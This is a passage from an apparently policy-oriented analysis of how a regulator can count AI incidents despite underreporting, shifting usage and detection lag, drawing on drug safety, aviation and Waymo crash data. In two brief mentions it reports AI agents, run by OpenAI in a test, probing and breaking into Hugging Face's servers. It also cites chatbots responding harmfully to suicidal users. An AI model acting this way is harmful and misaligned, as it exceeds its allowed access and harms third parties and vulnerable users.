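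Other results are mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern in one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy. In Japan, company representatives regularly visit hospitals and clinics during a new drug's first six months to ask about side effects. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) found that reports peaked within those six months for three of five drugs. The visits may have caused the early peaks, but the study had no comparable drugs without visits.

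An early peak can also reflect real harm, which a regulator would dismiss if it assumed every early peak was a reporting effect. A Japanese surveillance program for the arthritis drug iguratimod followed all patients, so it did not depend on doctors volunteering reports. According to *Effectiveness of drug safety measures*, reactions were most frequent just after launch and fell after the company introduced safety measures.

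The evidence doesn't justify a standard correction for a product's age. But AI companies often release new models, and each release may bring both closer attention and new faults. It would be safer to compare a model's first six months with its predecessor's first six months than with the predecessor's second year, when fewer reports come in.

### Drawing conclusions from incomplete reports

A regulator can sometimes learn about harm without knowing the reporting probability, as long as it can limit how much that probability varies. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, which aims to identify groups of people whom a system harms unusually often. They define the report-to-incidence ratio as

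$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{report})}{\Pr(\text{harm})}$$

This resembles the reporting probability, but it also counts mistaken reports, so it can exceed 1. For a particular group G, the same ratio is ρ_G. The method compares the group's share of reports, μ_G, with its share of the people who use the system, μ⁰_G. It follows from Bayes' rule that

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu^0_G} = \frac{\rho_G}{\rho} \times RR_G$$

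where RR_G is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. A group may therefore file a disproportionate share of reports because it suffers more harm, because it reports more readily, or both. Suppose its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. Then

$$RR_G \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. The relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the group experiences harm at least 40% more often than average.

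The result depends on the assumption about b, which we cannot confirm from the reports. If the group reports 75% more readily than average, the lower bound is 1.75 / 1.75 = 1, and the reports are no evidence of extra harm. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns against treating a disproportionate number of reports in FDA data as a measure of incidence.

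The same arithmetic works for AI companies. Suppose one company's agents account for 20% of hours and 35% of incident reports, which again gives a β of 1.75. If the company reports at most 25% more thoroughly than average, its agents' harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average. If it reports much more honestly than its competitors, its agents' harm rate may be no different from the average.

Comparing companies can't reveal a rise in the harm rate that affects all of them equally, because their shares of the reports would stay the same. To detect such a rise, the regulator could compare two periods using the same reasoning. If the expected number of reports doubles while use stays constant, and the reporting probability has risen by at most 25%, the harm rate has risen by a factor of at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. But if the actual counts are only 4 and 8, chance could still explain the increase.

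Dai and colleagues tested their method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They went through the reports in order of arrival, using tests that allow repeated checking. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the value of β. Those flags would have come between late February and late April 2021. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so detecting the problem at the time would have been harder.

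The researchers also used data on American mortgage applications, counting applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They knew who had been harmed and simulated who would report it. The average number of reports needed to flag a group ranged from 60 to nearly 30,000, and in some simulations the test had flagged no group after 40,000 reports.

The assumption about reporting failed in one set of mortgage simulations, where applicants in worse financial health were more likely to complain. One test, with β set at 1.6, raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, below the minimum of 1.2 that the researchers were looking for.

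Even the fastest vaccine result took 34 reports. At 4 reports a year, the AI regulator in the running example would need more than eight years to collect that many.

### Estimating the missing share

A regulator with two independent sources can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the sources contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m incidents appear in both, the estimated total is

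$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose companies report 40 near misses, a separate hotline for users records 50, and 5 appear in both. The companies have therefore reported 5 of the hotline's 50, or 10%. If they report the same share of all near misses, the total is about 40 / 0.10 = 400.

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in the overlap. Three matches would give a total of 667, and seven would give 286. The method works even less well for serious incidents. If companies report 4 of 40 and the hotline records 5, the expected overlap is half an incident, and there will often be no overlap.

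Independence is also hard to achieve. Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both sources, especially if one of them relies on press coverage. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. With 10 matches instead of 5, the regulator would estimate only 200 near misses. If users don't call the hotline when they know the company has filed a report, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

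Aviation has overlapping sources of incident reports that can be compared to estimate underreporting. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the agency's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

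An audit is more direct. Inspectors search a company's records for incidents and check how many it reported. If they find 20 near misses and the company reported 2 of them, the estimated reporting probability is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. If it reported 10 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 5% to 18%. At 4 near misses per million hours, inspectors would have to search a random sample of about 25 million hours of logs to find 100. They would need software to search that much, or they could start with complaints, refunds and emergency shutdowns, where incidents are more likely to turn up.

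Regulators can also look for incidents that nobody has reported. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes RADAR, an American project in which academic researchers have investigated possible drug reactions since 1998. It found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed, and led to changes in the drugs' labels. An AI regulator that started a similar search should keep its findings out of the trigger's usual count, because looking harder could otherwise set off the trigger even if incidents had not increased.

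### The incentive to stay silent

Methods for estimating missing reports matter more when reports have consequences. A company that reports an incident may face lawsuits, closer scrutiny and bad publicity. If reports can also help trigger stricter rules for the whole industry, each company has another reason not to report its incidents and to hope that its competitors don't report theirs.

Suppose 7 reports have arrived by December, and an eighth would trigger testing requirements that cost each company $10 million. A company then discovers an incident that it could conceal. If the regulator has a one in five chance of finding out, but too late to affect that year's count, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to cost the company less. The incentive to conceal is strongest when the count is just below the threshold, which is also when an accurate count matters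 most.

Companies can also obscure a danger even when they report the event. Lexchin describes the case of dexfenfluramine, a weight-loss drug known to cause high blood pressure in the lungs. When patients also had heart valve damage, which was a new finding, many of the manufacturer's reports listed the lung condition first, possibly to play down the valve damage. A regulator that only counted reports would have missed it.

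Vague rules make evasion easier. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for a problem it had denied. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

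### Encouraging companies to report

One remedy is a safe harbor, which protects companies from punishment for incidents they report promptly and honestly. Gailmard and colleagues recommend considering this for AI, with an exception for willful negligence or misconduct. The leading example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

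Railways copied this system with much less success. Like the original, their version promised confidentiality and was run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete strongly and have been reluctant to share technical information.

Fear of punishment is only part of the problem. In a review of 50 studies of health professionals, cited by Aung and colleagues, fear was associated with underreporting in 24% of the studies, ignorance of the reporting requirements in 95%, and lethargy in 77%. AI companies have lawyers who know the rules, so fear may matter more to them, but an easy form and a clear definition of what to report would probably help too.

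A safe harbor can protect a company from a fine for an incident it reports, but the report still counts toward triggering stricter rules. Companies therefore still have a reason to hide incidents, so penalties for concealment are also necessary. There is some evidence that reporting duties can change behavior. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the encryption loophole.

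Penalties for concealment work only if somebody can discover it, which is a good reason to accept reports from users and staff. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 60% would cut the necessary fine from $50 million to about $17 million. These reports could also provide the second source for capture-recapture.

Users are unlikely to supply enough reports on their own. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, but only 10% told a government agency. Patients supplied 9% of reports about drug reactions in 2014 (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*). Many patients didn't know that they could report a reaction or how to recognize one. Staff are better placed to notice incidents inside an AI company, but Wei and Heim point out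 that fear of reprisal can persist even when reports are anonymous.

The regulator could also make underreporting less rewarding by basing the trigger on estimated incidents instead of reported ones. Suppose two companies each have 10 incidents, and one reports 5 while the other reports 1. If the regulator counts only reports, the more honest company looks five times as dangerous. If audits show that the companies report 50% and 10% of their incidents, dividing each company's reports by its reporting rate gives 10 for both. Audits aren't precise enough to make this adjustment exact, especially for small companies, but even a rough adjustment would reduce the advantage of hiding incidents.

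## Changing deployment volume

Even if audits revealed every serious incident, the regulator would still have to divide the total by the amount of use to learn whether AI agents had become more dangerous. The answer depends heavily on how the regulator measures use.

### Choosing a denominator

The running example measures use in hours, but tasks, users or miles can also serve as the denominator. Two reasonable choices can give opposite trends. Suppose companies start giving their agents longer jobs, so that the average task takes four hours instead of two:

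| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use (million) | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Tasks (million) | 50 | 50 | None |
| Serious incidents | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.4 | 0.3 | −25% |
| Incidents per million tasks | 0.8 | 1.2 | +50% |

Agents have become safer per hour but more dangerous per task. If the regulator wants to know whether an agent or a person does a job more safely, it should use the rate per task, because the customer is choosing who does the job. The rate per hour is a better measure if something can go wrong at any moment while an agent is running.

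Measuring harm per hour of use can be misleading for AI because newer models may work faster. If a new model does the same work in half the time and causes the same number of incidents, the harm per hour doubles even though nobody is worse off. Measuring harm per user is easy, but it ignores how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone who runs agents all day.

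Driverless taxi crashes can likewise be counted per ride or per mile. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so crashes per mile are the natural measure of danger to the public. But if empty miles grow faster than rides, crashes per mile can fall while crashes per ride rise.

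### When the average hides a change in use

Even with a good denominator, an overall incident rate doesn't account for some hours or miles being riskier than others. Suppose agents spend 90 million of their 100 million hours on office work, with 0.2 incidents per million hours, and the other 10 million controlling payments and industrial equipment, with 2.2 incidents per million hours. That makes 18 + 22 = 40 incidents, an average of 0.4 per million hours. The table shows three ways the second year could differ.

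| | Office hours (million) | Rate | High-risk hours (million) | Rate | Incidents | Average rate | Rate at first year's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| More high-risk use | 70 | 0.2 | 30 | 2.2 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| More high-risk use, safer agents | 70 | 0.1 | 30 | 1.1 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| More office use, high-risk work more dangerous | 180 | 0.2 | 10 | 4.4 | 80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

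In the third row, high-risk use has tripled and agents have become twice as safe at every task. The two changes cancel out, so the regulator still sees 40 incidents in 100 million hours and may conclude that nothing has changed. The last row is more worrying because high-risk work has become twice as dangerous, but a large increase in office work has kept the average incident rate almost level.

To calculate the final column, the regulator applies each year's rates for the two kinds of work to the first year's hours. For the last row, that gives (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 4.4) / 100 = 0.62. This is a standard technique in public health, where statisticians compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations by assuming the same mix of ages in both. The adjusted rate shows whether agents have become more dangerous at the same work. It leaves out the harm from using them for riskier work,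 so the regulator needs the unadjusted figures too.

Waymo's mix of driving changed when it expanded to freeways around San Francisco, as Police1 reported. A passenger can ride 45 miles from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport, and one such trip adds as many miles as a series of short city rides. If freeways have fewer crashes per mile, Waymo's average crash rate can fall even if its cars get no better at city driving.

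### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars have some of the best incident data of any AI system. Companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the state's collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth.

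Crash rates for self-driving cars are easy to miscalculate because test miles and commercial miles are counted separately. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts test driving at just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. It separately gives 61.5 million miles since 2023 for Waymo, the only company with a permit for commercial deployment. Dividing the crashes from both kinds of driving by the test miles alone would make the cars look far more dangerous than they are.

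The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies nationwide to report crashes since 2021. Its order covers crashes that caused specified harm, such as property damage, an airbag deployment or an injury requiring hospital treatment, if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They had no official national mileage figures, so they used industry and company announcements to estimate about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

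In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, which may explain some of the fall in the rate. To explain all of it, the change would have to have removed about 740 reports, or more than 40% of the 1,760 expected in 2025 at the previous year's rate. That seems like a lot for a rule that applied for only half the year, though the mileage estimate could also be wrong.

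When a reporting rule changes, a regulator can keep crash counts comparable by counting only crashes that were reportable under both versions of the rule, such as those in which an airbag deployed. California will soon need to do something similar. New state rules, set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), expand collision reporting, so the number of reports may rise even if the number of crashes doesn't.

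### Waymo and human drivers

In a September 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives that distance as 271 million driverless miles, driven through June 2026. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

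An independent study that measured crashes differently reached a similar conclusion. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Here too, an average can hide local differences, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception.

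Depending on the source, driverless cars have 0.7, 1.3 or 5.4 incidents per million miles. The lowest figure covers only crashes with injuries, while the highest covers the whole industry and consists mostly of property-damage incidents. A trigger has to specify which kind of crash it counts and keep counting the same kind.

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is a good way to decide whether to allow them at all. It is a poor trigger for stricter rules, because Waymo's injury crashes could double to 1.4 per million miles and still be well below the human rate of 3.8. To notice the doubling, a regulator would have to compare Waymo's crash rate with its own past rate, and there is now enough data to do that. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At the current rate, that means about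 34 injury crashes a quarter, give or take 6, so a jump to 68 would be unmistakable.

### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, despite the company's low crash rate. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, a car seemed to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

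The department imposed the restriction because the failure kept happening. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the department told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions meant to prevent a repeat. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the California halt as the company's second there in 2026.

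No trigger based on crash rates would have fired, since there were no crashes to count. Even if there had been some, the overall crash rate would barely have changed. Suppose one mile in a thousand passes through a freeway work zone, and the crash rate there is 20 times as high as elsewhere. That raises the overall rate by only about 2%, even though road workers would face a serious danger.

The restriction may lead to more deaths if passengers now travel with human drivers who crash more often. But Waymo's average covers mostly ordinary driving and doesn't establish how safe its cars are around road crews. The department also kept the restriction narrow. Its April rules let it limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive, so it didn't have to restrict Waymo's city service.

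The restriction applies to one company, so it is closer to enforcement than to an escalation trigger. But an AI law could borrow the idea. If a company says it has fixed a failure and the same kind of failure happens again, the law could set stricter limits on the kind of use involved, regardless of the overall rate.

### Press reports compared with official reports

Most AI systems have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so researchers often use press reports of incidents. Abraham and colleagues tested this approach on driverless cars. They took 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, and compared the monthly counts with California's mandatory reports from 2019 onward. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

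The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing two months for slow press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no evidenced occurrence, through rare occurrence, rapid expansion and two "endemic" phases (one unmitigated and one mitigated), to rare and mitigated. They did this once with the press data and once with the official data. The results matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

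$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

The press data could even move in the wrong direction. In October 2023, Waymo's competitor Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's official collision reports fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none, while incidents in the press database rose because of the coverage.

The researchers looked at whether more driving explained the number of press incidents. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database contained 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. Monthly counts were flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents resulted from growing deployment rather than growing danger.

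That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The fall has a p-value of 0.274, so if there were no trend, a slope at least this large would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The incidents also came from several jurisdictions, while the miles were all driven in California. And the mileage comes from reports on testing, so it probably leaves out much of Waymo's commercial driving. Including those miles would presumably make the rate fall faster, which would support the researchers' conclusion.

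### Deepfakes and the case for expert judgement

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) or knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for exposure, they used the number of stars (a kind of public bookmark) that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

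After these adjustments, the level of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw number of incidents didn't surge until 2023. The jump remained after changes to several of the model's settings, including how quickly old stars lost weight. However, those checks can't establish that stars track use. People can star a tool without ever opening it, and a single person can make thousands of fakes with a commercial service that has no stars. The paper itself states that its phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, and not risk per use.

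The labels were also less stable than the jump. The six-phase system classified the period after March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, while a simpler three-phase version classified it as endemic and unmitigated. The researchers preferred the second label because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk in a lasting way. If a law had required stricter rules whenever a harm was "unmitigated", whether those rules applied would have depended on which version the regulator used.

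Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the technology should decide which phase a harm is in, using statistics as one input. They prefer this to automatic triggers based on counts. To demonstrate the approach, they read the press reports on driverless cars and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in the official data.

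This is weak support for relying on experts. The researchers did the exercise themselves instead of testing an independent panel, and the changes they found were in the number of cars on the road. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which is what a trigger is supposed to check. Their results are a strong argument against an automatic trigger based on press reports, but a much weaker one against an automatic trigger based on mandatory reports and reliable mileage, which showed the Cruise suspension.

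### Estimating trends from partial data

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more structured way to use judgement. An analyst starts with a precise question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe (SORT). For driverless cars, the question is how many incidents with injury or property damage occur per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year.

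The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues divide this evidence into tiers:

1. An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

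The overall confidence is only as high as that of the weakest estimate. For driverless cars, the crash reports are in the first tier, but the mileage is in the second, so confidence in the result is medium. The two trends then place the harm in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

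If the analyst can't estimate one of the trends or distinguish it from no change, the result is "unclassifiable". This was the result for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake scams. The option is useful because a regulator might otherwise mistake missing data for safety. A trigger would still need a rule for handling unclassifiable results. Without one, companies might be able to avoid stricter rules by withholding usage figures, so an unclassifiable result should at least lead to a demand for the data.

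The main case study examines how often chatbots encourage thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, in conversations with people in the United States about these subjects. The researchers estimated exposure, meaning the number of such conversations, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its market share, and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They estimated harm using OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly.

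| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The result is "mitigating", because the harmful share fell while use tripled. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The result was mitigating in 58.6% of the simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

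Even this modest confidence depends on one company's tests. The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by OpenAI's failure rate, so the apparent improvement rests on the assumption that every chatbot improved as much as OpenAI's. The tests also used especially difficult conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The estimates cover harmful responses and don't measure how many people hurt themselves.

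Still, the case shows how raw counts can mislead. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 between the two years, which would look alarming in isolation. But a regulator concerned with total harm has reason for alarm anyway, because harmful responses increased by about two-thirds, even on the estimates behind the "mitigating" label.

### An incident index for insurers

Insurers want to know the same thing as regulators because they have to price the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, built an index for the most advanced AI systems called the incident-to-usage ratio, which divides a measure of incidents by a measure of usage. The ratio falls when usage grows faster than incidents. One passage in the paper calls it "usage-to-incidents", but the calculation always divides incidents by usage.

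The incident measure averages press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage measure averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI, which counts double. Every series is set to 1 in 2023 where data exist. By 2025, incidents had reached 3.77 and usage 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 0.196, a drop of just over 80%.

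Trout and colleagues checked whether the ratio's decline depended on any particular source by recalculating it without one or two of the series at a time. The ratio declined in 44 of 45 versions. Leaving out a single series gave a final ratio between 0.11 and 0.31.

So the direction is fairly robust, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much safer AI has become. Businesses spent 25 times as much on AI in 2025 as in 2023, but there is little reason to expect that alone to cause 25 times as many incidents. Newer models also process more text to answer the same question, which inflates usage. A banned account counted as an incident may represent harm that the company prevented. The paper acknowledges most of these problems and describes its finding as directional.

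The only comparison that uses the same company's data for both the numerator and the denominator shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5%. Better detection may have increased the number of moderation actions, in which case the true improvement was larger. But the gap between a 12.5% improvement in one year and an 80% improvement in two years is a reason not to base a trigger on an index like this one.

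### What usage data to require

Researchers have had to resort to GitHub stars and company announcements because AI companies don't have to report how much people use their systems. California's new rules for driverless cars are a useful precedent. They require data on miles traveled, system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, which gives the state both halves of the calculation. For AI agents, a regulator would need companies to report at least the following every month:

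- Active hours, completed tasks and users, so that the regulator can check whether the trend depends on the denominator.
- A breakdown by type of work and by what the agent is allowed to do, such as spend money, run code or control equipment.
- How much of the work a person supervises.
- The model version, because a new release can change the harm rate overnight.
- Use inside the company, including testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test and would not appear in any customer statistics.

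Incident reports should use the same categories, or the regulator won't be able to match incidents to hours.

With these data on exposure, the regulator could adjust its threshold as use grows. In the running example, a trigger set at 8 reports gives a false alarm 55% of the time once use has doubled. Raising the threshold to 13 would cut that to about 6%. The trigger would also detect a doubling of the harm rate 81% of the time, up from 55% before use grew, because greater use provides more evidence.

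Dividing incidents by usage also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their usage. Agents that sit idle overnight could add millions of safe hours to the total. The law would have to define an active hour, and auditors could compare the reported totals with billing and computing records. Some use would still go unmeasured, because people can download certain models and run them on their own machines. For those models, the regulator would have to estimate usage from surveys and cloud providers' data, and should report a range instead of a single rate.

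## Detection lag

Companies' servers record usage automatically, so a regulator could know in January how many hours AI agents ran in December, but it might not learn until autumn what went wrong in those hours. Until then, recent use looks safer than it was.

### Where the time goes

Six things have to happen before a new danger leads to a stricter rule. In the hypothetical case below, a software update makes a hospital's AI agent copy wrong doses into some patients' records.

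| Stage | In this case | Time | Does a reporting deadline shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm develops | Patients take the wrong doses and gradually fall ill | 1 month | No |
| Someone notices | Doctors see more kidney failure than usual | 2 months | No |
| Someone attributes it to the AI system | Engineers trace the wrong doses to the agent | 3 months | No |
| A report arrives | The developer tells the regulator | 15 days | Yes |
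| The regulator analyzes it | Officials check the report and look for similar ones | 3 months | No |
| A rule takes effect | Developers must test updates before release | 6 months | No |

The whole process takes about fifteen and a half months. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours would save 12 days, or less than 3% of the total. A company that investigates slowly gets longer to report, because neither deadline starts before the company has found signs of an incident. The earlier stages can be slow even when the evidence is in computer logs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates the agents' first probing of the site to May, nearly two months before the main breach.

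Unusual harms are easier to trace quickly to their cause. American infants began receiving a rotavirus vaccine in late 1998, and by July 1999 reports of intussusception, a rare bowel obstruction, had suggested a serious problem (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). Heart attacks are common, and *The Tell-Tale Heart* notes that in the early 2000s a doctor would have been very unlikely to connect one with the painkiller rofecoxib. Harm from AI probably varies in the same way. Engineers can trace an agent that breaks into another company's servers, but a patient who delayed treatment on a chatbot's advice looks like any other patient who came in late.

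Faster reports don't guarantee faster action. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that for drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first report of the reaction, and three years from that report to the first withdrawal. When the first report came sooner, withdrawal did not follow it any more quickly. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same researchers, covered 95 drugs linked to deaths and found that the time from the first reported death to withdrawal had not improved in 60 years. Both studies cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they can't show how often waiting was the right decision. An escalation trigger should at least shorten the time between report and action, because lawmakers have already written the rule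 it brings into force.

### Why the latest figures look too low

Suppose the harm rate in the running example doubles at the start of the year. The agents now cause 80 serious incidents a year, which are expected to produce 8 reports, 2 for each quarter's incidents. Of these reports, 25% arrive in the same quarter as the incident and another 25% in each of the next three quarters.

By the end of the year, the regulator has received on average both reports about the first quarter, 1.5 about the second, 1 about the third and 0.5 about the fourth, for a total of 5 of the year's 8. Last year's count of 4 is complete, so harm seems to have risen by 25% when it has doubled. A trigger set at 8 reports would have a 13% chance of firing at this point and a 55% chance once the last reports arrive nine months later.

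Counting reports by the date they arrive gives a somewhat higher total of 6.5, because 1.5 late reports about last year's incidents partly offset the shortfall in this year's reports. But that total mixes harm from two years. It is better to compare the reports the regulator had received by the end of each year about that year's incidents, which doubled from an average of 2.5 last year to 5 this year.

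### Estimating the reports still to come

Epidemiologists have the same problem, since reporting delays range from days for influenza to years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*. They correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates how many cases have already occurred, including those nobody has reported yet. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version based on the chain ladder, a method insurers use for late claims.

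The regulator starts with a table of reports by incident date and arrival date. Near misses make a clearer illustration than serious incidents because there are more of them. The running example has 40 near-miss reports a year, so a doubling would bring 80, or 20 for each quarter. At the end of the year, the table would on average look like this:

| Quarter of incident | Arrived same quarter | One quarter later | Two later | Three later | Received so far | Completeness | Estimated total | Standard deviation of estimate |
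|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 15 | 75% | 20 | 5.2 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | – | – | 10 | 50% | 20 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 5 | – | – | – | 5 | 25% | 20 | 8.9 |

The dashes mark reports that haven't arrived yet. They form a triangle, so epidemiologists call the table a reporting triangle. The regulator estimates how complete the recent counts are from older quarters, for which all the reports are in. If 25% of those reports arrived in the same quarter as the incident, the 5 reports about the fourth quarter will probably grow to 5 / 0.25 = 20.

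The newest estimate is the least certain because the regulator multiplies a small number, along with its random variation, by four. One extra report about the fourth quarter raises the estimate by 4, while one about the first quarter raises it by 1. In English norovirus data, Johnson and colleagues' estimates were also worst for the most recent day. They measured the uncertainty by rerunning their method using only the data available on earlier dates and comparing its estimates with the final counts. The method improved on uncorrected figures in every dataset, but those datasets contained far more cases than an AI regulator is likely to have.

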